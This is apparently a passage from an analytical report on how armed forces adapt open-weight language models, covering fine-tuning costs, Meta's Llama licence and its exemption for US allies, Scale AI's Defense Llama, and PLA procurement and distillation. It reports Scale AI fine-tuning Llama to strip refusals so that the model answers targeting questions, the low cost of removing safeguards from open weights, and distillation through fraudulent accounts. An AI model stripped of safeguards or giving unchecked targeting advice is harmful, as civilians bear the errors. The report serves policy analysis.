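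Pretraining the same model on one trillion tokens would take 7.8 × 10^22 operations by the formula, over 6,000 times as many as the fine-tuning. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first Llama, supports the estimate. It lists 135,168 A100-hours for the 13-billion-weight version, equal to more than 15 years on a single A100, while the formula at 40 percent gives about 174,000 hours. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids this expense, which is the main reason conversion costs so little.

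Actual projects use more computing than the example, but still a small amount. The final training of the third TRACLM took 26 hours on four A100s, or 104 chip-hours. SALUTE took about 166 chip-hours on Nvidia's much faster B200. Rousseau and colleagues estimated that training their largest version used about 30 kilowatt-hours and that generating its questions and answers with GPT-4.1-mini used another 59, for a total of 89. Meta reported using 36,000 kilowatt-hours, about 400 times the French total, to pretrain the 7-billion-weight version of the first Llama, which is similar in size.

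Preparing the data can therefore take more computing time than training on it. Ruiz and Sell's figures suggest the same, since the 26 hours for TRACLM rose to about 72 when they included the time to generate its examples. These figures also leave out salaries and most failed attempts. TRACLM took several months of experiments, and EdgeRunner had three Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience check most of its test questions. Skilled people's time is probably the largest part of the cost of adapting a model, and it is much harder to measure than chip-hours.

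### Measured gains

Park and colleagues provide the clearest record of what each stage adds. They tested their model on 2,638 open-ended questions, which another language model graded from 0 to 100, and on 973 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from passages of doctrine and defense news kept out of the training data. The last column averages scores from the five general tests run on every version, including tests of school mathematics and university-level knowledge.

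| Model | Open-ended defense questions | Multiple-choice defense questions (% correct) | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before adaptation | 56.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| After continued pretraining | 60.7 | 78.5 | 63.0 |
| After instruction tuning | 63.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 |
| After preference optimisation | 64.5 | 86.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 72.3 | 92.2 | 82.0 |

The model gained 14 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and lost almost nothing on the general tests. Part of the gain came from learning to answer questions at all, because the team started with the version of Qwen3 without instruction tuning. The adapted model beat Alibaba's own chat version by about 9 points on both defense tests. These scores may also overstate the gain, because the same Qwen model generated both the training questions and the test questions. However, two people with defense experience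 scored a sample of 100 answers and also ranked the adapted model above the Qwen chat version, 62.8 to 55.4.

The French results are more modest. The version with the most varied training data answered 65.6 percent of 2,083 multiple-choice defense questions correctly, up from 57.5 percent for the original Mistral model. It gave the right meaning for 14.8 percent of military acronyms, up from 3.9 percent, and the right answer to 11.3 percent of short factual questions, up from 5.6 percent. Its score on an English-language general knowledge test fell from 53.2 to 48.4.

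FitzGerald and colleagues claimed that their EdgeRunner model matched GPT-5 on military tasks. They tested both models on four sets of questions, covering infantry and other combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations, and general military knowledge, with three settings for how long each model reasoned. The EdgeRunner model was significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference.

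"Parity" is too strong for some of these results. At the middle reasoning setting, EdgeRunner's model had 39 percent more error than GPT-5 on cyber operations, but this counted as a tie because the set contained only 142 questions. The company sells the system it tested, and it withholds the questions and absolute scores on national security grounds. On the military tests, it compared the adapted model with GPT-5 but not with gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, so the results do not show how much the fine-tuning contributed. On general tests, it did compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and the only significant loss was in school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting.

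Newer general models can quickly erase such gains, as TRACLM shows. On 577 questions from Army officer courses, its third generation scored 69.9 percent, against 60.8 percent for Mistral's own chat version of the same 7-billion-weight base model. Asked about supplies for an advancing brigade, TRACLM also correctly identified "Class V" as ammunition, while Zephyr, a general chatbot built on the same base model, took it to mean repair parts. But the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 72.9 percent on the officers' questions with no special Army training. An army that wants to keep its advantage must repeat the adaptation when better base models appear, though it can reuse most of its data.

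### What fine-tuning does not supply

Fine-tuning cannot give a model information that is missing from the training data. Ruiz and Sell used unclassified doctrine, and Park and colleagues list limited coverage of classified procedures as a limitation. A model trained on unclassified doctrine can explain how the US Army says it fights, but it does not contain current war plans or the radar signature of a particular aircraft. An army cannot extract a rival's secrets from a public model that never contained them. It can train the model on its own secrets, but it then has to guard the adapted weights as closely as the documents, since a model can repeat parts of its training data.

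A language model also needs connections to other equipment. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about possible military uses and assessed its answers. They judged that language models could readily summarise documents and draft reports, but that logistics work such as planning routes or tracking stock would require integration with other tools. A chatbot's answers are weak evidence of what chatbots can do, and models have since become much better at operating other software. But weapons still require integration. A working version of AVIC's jamming system, for example, would need a radar receiver, a transmitter and a tested link between them.

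Testing is another gap. Johansson and Riihonen got different suggestions from Copilot when they repeated a conversation on another day, and argued that military systems would therefore need extensive testing. The tests described above are mostly written questions with known answers. They measure whether a model has learned doctrine, but not whether a tired staff officer will notice its mistakes or how the model will respond when an enemy feeds it false reports. Park and colleagues restrict their model to research and say it is not meant for real operations.

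Commanders also need to know when they can rely on a model. The original developer's safety training gives them limited help and other states limited protection, because further training may or may not remove the model's built-in refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues regarded refused or deflected requests as a problem for legitimate military users, and were still preparing tests of how often their model produced them.

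Secret archives, sensors, test ranges and experienced staff cost far more than $50 of computing, and they do not come with the model's weights. Large armed forces already have these resources, so they are likely to gain more military value from an open-weight model than a small army or an armed group would.

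## What licences forbid, and Meta's exemption for US and allied defense

A company that publishes model weights can attach legal terms to them, but an army can fine-tune the downloaded weights without asking the company. Meta has forbidden military use of Llama since the first version. The ban had done little to stop Chinese military research when Meta began to make exceptions in November 2024, first for the US government and its contractors and then for US allies.

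### How a model licence works

Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy or alter it, and a licence is the owner's permission to copy or alter it on certain conditions. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, written for the first Llama, lets users copy, share and modify the model for non-commercial research, subject to a list of restrictions. Users accept the agreement by clicking a button or by using the software. Any breach ends the permission automatically, and lawsuits go to the courts of San Mateo County, California.

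From Llama 2 onward, Meta put the forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, which the licence makes binding. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, for example, requires users to follow both the policy and trade law. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* lists weapon development and "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" among prohibited activities that could kill or injure people. Users promise not to use the model for these activities or let others do so.

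Every part of this arrangement is weak against a foreign army, starting with acceptance of the licence. A soldier who gets the files from a colleague never clicks to accept the terms, and a court might doubt that running the software counts as agreeing to terms the soldier never saw. Meta could instead sue for copyright infringement, which requires no agreement. But US copyright law protects the work of human authors, and a training program sets the model's weights, so it is uncertain whether copyright covers them.

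Meta also has to find out about a breach. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user shares them. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting violations, so the company relies at least partly on tip-offs. The ChatBIT project came to light because its developers published a paper. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers examined in 2023 disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules.

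Terminating a licence ends the user's legal permission, but the files keep working. Meta's last resort would be a lawsuit, but foreign governments are generally immune from suit in US courts. There is an exception for commercial activity, though building an intelligence tool for one's own army is hard to describe as commerce. Meta would also struggle to prove a financial loss, since it gave the model away. If it won anyway, it would need a Chinese court to enforce a California judgment against the Chinese military. The technology news site Gizmodo wrote that Meta had no recourse over ChatBIT, and in practice that seems right.

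The terms are easier to enforce against companies that do business in the United States. A court can seize an American arms maker's assets, and a cloud provider that hosts Llama can cut off a customer. Until November 2024, the ban therefore probably restrained American defense contractors more than the PLA. It did not stop all US military use, since the US Army's Research and Analysis Center built the second generation of TRACLM on Llama 2, perhaps with Meta's private consent.

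### The terms that applied to ChatBIT

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The first Llama, the more likely base for ChatBIT, had no separate acceptable use policy. If the group used it, the relevant terms are in its research licence.

That licence is stricter than the later policy in some respects. It forbids using the model, modified versions of it, or any data it produces for "military purposes" or for surveillance, including research on surveillance. ChatBIT is a modified version designed for military intelligence, so it breaks the ban on military purposes. Its academic setting would not excuse it, because the licence allows only research use and bans military purposes even in research.

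Researchers whom Meta had approved could not transfer or sublicense their permission, so a group that took the leaked weights from BitTorrent would have had no permission from Meta. If the group had downloaded Llama 2, it would have had a licence but broken the licence's terms. Meta could call the project unauthorized in either case. The AVIC work on radar jamming is a simpler case because the researchers named Llama 2, and the Llama 2 policy bans warfare.

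Montgomery treated any use by the PLA as a breach, but neither the research licence nor the Llama 2 policy names China or any country's armed forces. Both forbid certain activities to everyone, so they applied to a US Army planner as much as to a Chinese one. Three days after Reuters published Montgomery's statement, Meta gave the US military permission that the PLA did not have.

### The exemption for the United States and its allies

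Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change on 4 November 2024 in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He wrote that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to companies supporting them. He named 14 partners: four defense contractors (Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Anduril and Palantir), three consultancies (Deloitte, Booz Allen and Accenture Federal Services) and seven technology companies (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, Snowflake, Databricks and Scale AI).

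Some of the uses were close to ordinary office work. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin (2024) had added it to an internal text-processing tool that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using. Amazon and Microsoft hosted Llama on secure cloud services for government customers. Scale AI was doing more plainly military work, fine-tuning the model to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses.

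Meta then extended the permission in two steps. According to Joel Kaplan's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, it added Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership, in late 2024. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, wrote that Meta might add other countries "in consultation with the US government".

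Meta made these exceptions without removing the ban from its public terms. Galvin reported for Euronews, in *Meta to grant EU institutions access to AI model Llama*, that the terms still barred military use at the time of the September extension. The Llama 4 policy repeats the ban and contains no exception for any government. The Llama 3 policy on Meta's website in August 2026 still included the ban. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for prohibited uses and says it will consider requests case by case. Clegg and Kaplan announced the permission but gave no detailed conditions, so it is unclear whether it covers, for example, the control of weapons.

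The Llama 4 policy also withholds rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based mainly in the European Union. A French or German arms maker that wanted to use such a model on reconnaissance photographs would therefore need Meta to waive both this restriction and the ban on military use. Kaplan's post doesn't mention the EU restriction.

Permission now depends mainly on who the user is. A PLA analyst who uses Llama to summarise foreign news reports for a military staff breaks the terms, while a US analyst can do the same work with Meta's approval. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, made this comparison the day after the announcement, observing that ChatBIT was roughly what Meta was now letting US contractors build. Ukraine and India appear in neither announcement, so their armed forces would have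 to ask Meta for permission. How the model is used still matters somewhat on paper, because both posts say that governments must use AI ethically and in line with international law, though they leave it to the governments to do so.

Meta's exemption resembles arms export policy, under which a government may supply fighter aircraft to its allies and refuse them to its rivals. Treating the two differently is not inherently inconsistent. But a manufacturer can withhold an aircraft from a country that is not allowed to buy it, whereas Meta had already published the weights. The exemption gave American and allied forces legal certainty and some help from Meta's partners, but it did not reduce the PLA's access to the models.

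Kaplan's post lists privacy, fine-tuning on secret material and use on devices in the field as advantages of Llama. All of these come from having the weights, so a Chinese military institute with a downloaded copy has them too.

### Defense Llama

Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data and holds Pentagon contracts, launched a military version of Llama on the day of Clegg's post. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes a model built on Llama 3 for uses such as planning operations and working out how an enemy might attack a US base. The model is available only in controlled US government environments, through Scale's Donovan platform.

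DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that Scale AI had been configuring and fine-tuning the model over the previous year. Some staff of the combatant commands, which direct US military operations, were already using it on classified networks. The work must have begun before Meta announced the exemption. Scale AI presents the model as a collaboration with Meta, so Meta had probably agreed to the work privately.

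One of Scale AI's main aims was to get rid of refusals. Dan Tadross, who led the company's federal work, told DefenseScoop that ordinary models would not properly answer some questions about war planning, even on secure military networks. An officer running an exercise might get an answer recommending a diplomatic solution. Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy. It then used human feedback to adjust the tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

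In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian building. Defense Llama gave a long answer that mentioned the distance to civilian facilities, the strength of the target and the time available, while another commercial model declined to answer. Defense Llama also answered a question about Iran's tactics against coalition forces, which the other model again declined. Meta's later policy for Llama 4 forbids users to remove safety measures intentionally, so an ordinary user who did so would break the terms, but any army with the weights can remove them whether or not Meta permits it.

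Three weeks after the launch, The Intercept (2024) published sharp criticism of an advertisement on Scale AI's website. The advertisement showed Defense Llama recommending guided bombs in response to a question about destroying a concrete building with little harm to surrounding civilians. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors, including a reference to a 500-pound bunker-busting bomb that the United States does not have. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the choice of bomb is only one of many factors in limiting civilian deaths, and that teams of specialists normally make such decisions. Ball, Bryant and N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, all thought the question was badly posed because it gave almost no information about the building.

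Scale AI replied that the example was hypothetical and did not represent what the working model would say, and it added a caption saying the image was for demonstration only. Meta declined to comment. Scale AI's reply has some merit, because a mock-up is poor evidence about a product, and the answer in DefenseScoop's demonstration did raise some of the considerations that the experts found missing. But Scale AI ran that demonstration itself, and its launch announcement gives no test results. Jenzen-Jones also argued that users without specialist knowledge are the most likely to ask such a question and the least likely to notice a wrong answer, a concern that applies beyond this advertisement.

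Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University who studies automated warfare, told The Intercept that relying on the chatbot in this way seemed to bypass the legal duties of military planners. Training a model on the law of war does not resolve that concern, because those duties fall on people, who must judge the facts of a particular attack.

Meta was already an investor in Scale AI when it announced the exemption, and its financial interest in the company's military business has since grown. In June 2025 it took a 49 percent stake as part of a $14 billion deal and hired Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract in May 2026, five times the size of a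 deal from the previous September. The contract is for sifting data and supporting decisions, so it does not show how much the armed forces use Defense Llama. Meta can still profit, through its stake, from a military market that its public terms close to most Llama users.

### Meta's reasons and the critics' case

Clegg's main argument was about standards. He expected one family of open models to become the basis for AI development worldwide, as Linux did for servers and Android did for phones, whether or not the United States took part. He argued that if American models filled that role, the United States would keep its technological edge and the standard would reflect democratic values. Otherwise, Chinese models might fill it. Kaplan repeated the argument in 2025. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg added that restricting access to foreign open models would not work and asked Washington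 to remove obstacles facing American ones, as Nolan reported.

The comparison with Linux helps Meta less than it seems to. Linux became a standard under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, and rival armed forces use it too. China's Kylin operating system, which began at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, is now based on Linux. A popular American model could give American companies influence over software tools, technical habits and the market for support, but not control over who uses the model or for what. A foreign army's version would keep only those of the developer's values that the army wanted.

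Meta also had a political reason to make this argument. Members of Congress were calling for controls on open models, and a company that supplied the US military could more easily present open release as a national asset. Meyer read Clegg's post largely as an attempt to establish Meta's version of "open source" as the right one. This reading explains why a post about defense contracts devoted so much space to standards, though it doesn't make Meta's argument wrong.

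Some coverage linked the decision to the Reuters report on ChatBIT. Digital Watch's *Meta supports national security with Llama AI for US agencies* noted that it followed concerns about foreign misuse. The announcement came three days after the report, which made it look like damage control. Meyer doubted that it was, because Meta could hardly have arranged so many partnerships over a weekend. Scale AI's year of work on Defense Llama supports this view. The report could still have affected the announcement's date or wording, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

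Before the exemption, Meta could tell any government that it did not allow its models to be used for war. Afterwards, it could object to Chinese military use only on the grounds that the PLA was not a military it had approved. American and allied officials may find that sufficient, but a Chinese researcher or a government outside the alliance has little reason to respect a rule that exempts the country where Meta is based.

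### Other open-weight licences

The licences of several important open-weight models don't ban military use. The Chinese company DeepSeek prohibited any military use of the models it released in 2023 and 2024, but in January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires users to do little more than keep the copyright notice. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under the same licence that August. Apache 2.0 adds conditions about marking changed files and suing over patents, but neither licence restricts what the software is used for.

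| Model | Licence | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| First Llama (2023) | Meta's research licence | Forbidden |
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 (2023–2025) | Meta's community licences | Forbidden, except for users Meta approves |
| DeepSeek models before R1 (2023–2024) | DeepSeek's own licence | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | MIT | No restriction |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
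| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are fully open-source licences. A licence that bans military use cannot fully qualify as open source, even if it exempts allies. Developers who want the widest adoption also have a practical reason to choose these standard licences, because companies' lawyers already know them.

Meta released its smaller model under the Apache 2.0 licence. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's page for the compressed weights, lists only two kinds of use as out of scope: those that break the law, including trade law, and those that break the licence. The page also mentions a usage policy, but Apache 2.0 does not require anyone to follow one. The model can plan and carry out tasks with other software, and it runs on consumer hardware without a network connection, which would suit an isolated military system.

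Montgomery's statement that any PLA use of Meta's models is unauthorized is therefore out of date, at least for copyright permission. The licence for Muse Glimmer gives the PLA the same permission as everyone else. DeepSeek-R1's licence does too, so Chinese military bodies that buy systems built on it do not need an exemption.

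## The Chinese military's turn to Chinese open models and to distillation

Since early 2025, most public evidence about language models in the Chinese military has concerned Chinese models rather than Llama. ChatBIT became known through a research paper, but much of the newer evidence comes from procurement notices, in which PLA units list what they want to buy. Other papers describe distillation from closed American models.

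### The arrival of DeepSeek

China's defense industry was already working with Chinese models before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2024 an academy under the arms maker NORINCO applied to patent a military intelligence model built on ChatGLM, an open-weight family from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. In Haver's description of the design, developers would collect public material, informants' reports, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical data on weapons. They would turn this material into nine datasets for fine-tuning the model, using a low-cost method of the same general type as LoRA. Military specialists would check the training examples and update them periodically.

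DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that does not restrict military use, and PLA units soon began asking for it. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement website, which carries about 25,000 a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months.

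The notices suggest that the PLA prefers DeepSeek to Alibaba's Qwen. In an investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. The two investigations overlap because Jamestown gave Reuters its study in advance. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, according to Cheung and Lau. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computing equipment based mainly on Huawei processors. Its defense contracts are all for AI hardware, and the DeepSeek model is free to download, so a "DeepSeek" contract may pay mostly for servers.

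DeepSeek also had political appeal. Chinese writers present it as a step towards "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology and more control at home. Haver reports that researchers at a Chinese police university had warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. But Chinese models can run on foreign chips. Reuters found 35 recent patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a group of universities with defense ties that cited Nvidia's A100. Only 15 of these institutions' AI patent applications cited Huawei's Ascend chips.

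### Backers and sceptics

In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to attack small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take a team of planners 48 hours.

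Reuters could not verify the Xi'an claim or establish whether all the products in its review existed. The comparison with human planners is also odd, because a team that got through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would spend about 17 seconds on each, far too little for serious analysis.

DeepSeek has influential supporters in the defense establishment, including researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and at an aircraft design institute in Chengdu that belongs to the state-owned company AVIC. According to one paper from the university, DeepSeek used about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class models. Another Chinese paper says DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so outsiders cannot check either figure.

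The clearest statement of actual use comes from a senior engineer at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. But his team works for a defense company, and a design office can use a chatbot much as a civilian engineering firm does.

Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. According to Cheung and Lau, the "more compact" V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes proposes unstable or risky tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The description of V3 as more compact is puzzling, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions of both have 671 billion weights. Evaluations by defense research institutes also found that response times fluctuated, that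 results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, and that the test samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

Other Chinese analysts fear that openness itself could lead to data leaks or enemy manipulation. The second fear is reasonable, since an enemy can download the same base model and search for inputs that make it fail. DeepSeek's supporters propose security checks in response, and even they say that military testing must confirm its advantages and that humans must keep authority over it.

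### What the procurement records show

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals issued in 2023 and 2024, before R1 came out. According to CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"*, most had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. Another CSET study counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. Only 338 of those organisations won more than one, so the PLA was trying a large number of suppliers.

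In the April 2026 article *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick extended the work to language models. They found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek. One request was for DeepSeek for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems, and another was for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles.

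On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that added several more notices. It mainly covered the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The Republican chairmen of both committees want to keep those models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress the PLA's interest. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the news agency IANS, describes the military records in detail.

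| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI for an office network, with local adaptation | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range in Anhui Province | DeepSeek and other large models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
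| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May (probably 2026) | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | IANS |
| 2 July (probably 2026) | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
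| 10 July (probably 2026) | A cyber range | DeepSeek | IANS |

These notices show that the PLA wants the models, but they don't establish that it uses them. A unit may cancel a purchase, receive a system that does not work, or leave a working one idle. The May document that named four model families was only a request for comments. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that procurement documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption, yet they also write that their findings show the PLA "deploying" these models, which procurement requests alone cannot show.

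The notices still indicate what PLA buyers expect. By 2026, buyers were listing several Chinese model families side by side, so they apparently considered the models somewhat interchangeable. The condition that all four families work on an isolated network would be hard to meet without the weights.

The two cyber range notices may concern the same project. A cyber range is a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. Both notices specify DeepSeek and require "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". If the July notice dates from 2025, it could easily be a later stage of the Anhui purchase four months earlier. If it dates from 2026, as seems likelier, the gap is sixteen months, which is long for one PLA purchase of this kind. The second notice could then be for an expansion of the first range, or another unit could have copied the wording. IANS gives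 neither a project number nor the buyer's name for the July notice, so it is safer to count one confirmed project than two.

The House report also says that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau to be responsible for signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In US intelligence reports, that phrase generally means that information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

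The PLA can run a published model without the developer's cooperation, just as it could run Llama without Meta's, so tenders that name DeepSeek do not establish that the company "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, as a US State Department spokesperson told Reuters. Repeated meetings at Zhipu would suggest a closer relationship, perhaps one involving technical help or unpublished models, if the committees are right about who the visitors were.

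### Distillation from closed models

The PLA and Chinese defense institutions have also used American models that they cannot download. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of Jamestown analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters checked the literature and found about two dozen more.

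One paper came from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could explain military software but considered outside AI services unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize computer code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The resulting model could run entirely within military networks.

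Reuters describes the code given to GPT-3.5 as sensitive, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own concern about secrecy. The unit would have had to send the code to a service outside its control to get a summary from GPT-3.5. It most likely used less sensitive code for training and kept the classified code for the local model.

In another case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies social media posts. Anthropic said it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards.

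Cheung said these researchers were trying to capture the expensive reasoning of Western models as well as their answers. The two cases above only weakly support that claim, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family, and summarising code or writing sample posts does not require advanced reasoning. The claim may fit other papers in the collection better.

The Reuters article describes two more uses of distillation, both to shrink a model, and does not name an American source model for either. In 2024 researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting after losing its communications. In a 2026 study, the PLA's Academy of Military Science ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones,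 ships and unmanned submarines.

This kind of distillation usually relies on the larger model's probabilities. Suppose a large model judges that a photograph has a 0.80 probability of showing a destroyer, 0.19 of showing a frigate and 0.01 of showing a fishing boat. If the smaller model gives those three answers probabilities of q1, q2 and q3, training adjusts its weights to reduce

L = −(0.80 log q1 + 0.19 log q2 + 0.01 log q3)

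L is lowest when the two models' probabilities match. Matching them teaches the smaller model that destroyers look more like frigates than like fishing boats, which the label "destroyer" alone would not convey. Users of a closed chatbot generally see only its text, so they train the smaller model to reproduce its written answers instead. This works, but each answer carries less information about the original model than the probabilities would.

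Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than the models they learn from and that distillation transfers only "selected capabilities". SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026), however, said the technique had let China match the most advanced American models with far less computing. The military papers describe small models for narrow tasks and do not show such parity. These models suit a drone but would not give the PLA an equivalent of the latest Claude.

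The largest alleged case of distillation is commercial. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 28.8 million exchanges from Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy legitimate customer might make as many, so a developer would have to spot links between the accounts to detect the distillation. If the allegation is true and Alibaba used the answers to train Qwen, the PLA could benefit from Claude by downloading Qwen.

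China rejected the American accusations about distillation, saying that Washington was pursuing AI "hegemonism" and that US companies had done similar things. Moonshot AI denied the Trump administration's claim that it had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. These replies concern the general dispute over distillation. China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not answer Reuters' questions about the military papers.

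PLA researchers have also begun to worry about distillation. In January 2026 a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on how an outsider could copy a model's abilities through its public outputs, and proposed ways to mask the information those outputs reveal.

### How capable open-weight models have become

When the ChatBIT paper appeared, Meta could fairly call the model behind it outdated. The best open-weight models are now much closer to the best closed ones. Moonshot claimed near-frontier performance for Kimi K3 when it released the weights in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 the same month with test results that put it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Developers choose which results to publish, so these rankings may overstate their models' performance.

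The House report also cites other sources, mainly on cyber attack. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, without human help. In the developer's tests, the model performed comparably to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because of the danger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, but that ranking covers only open-weight models and doesn't confirm the comparison with Mythos Preview.

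The committees concluded that Chinese models no longer lag safely six months behind American ones in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their example supports this only narrowly, because it shows a lag of five months. That is also close to the average lag of seven months since 2023 that the research group Epoch AI estimated and Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress.

More importantly, anyone can download Zhipu's model, whereas Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview. The committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars of computing, a trivial sum for a military cyber unit. The report also cites public accounts of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins involved the sort of work that the PLA's cyber range notices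 describe, though they were not military operations.

### Other armed forces

Military adaptation of open models is better documented in the United States and allied countries than in China. Some US commands were already using Defense Llama when Scale AI announced it. The evidence of military use is weaker for the US Army's TRACLM, the French models and South Korea's SALUTE, which is built on the Chinese model Qwen3.

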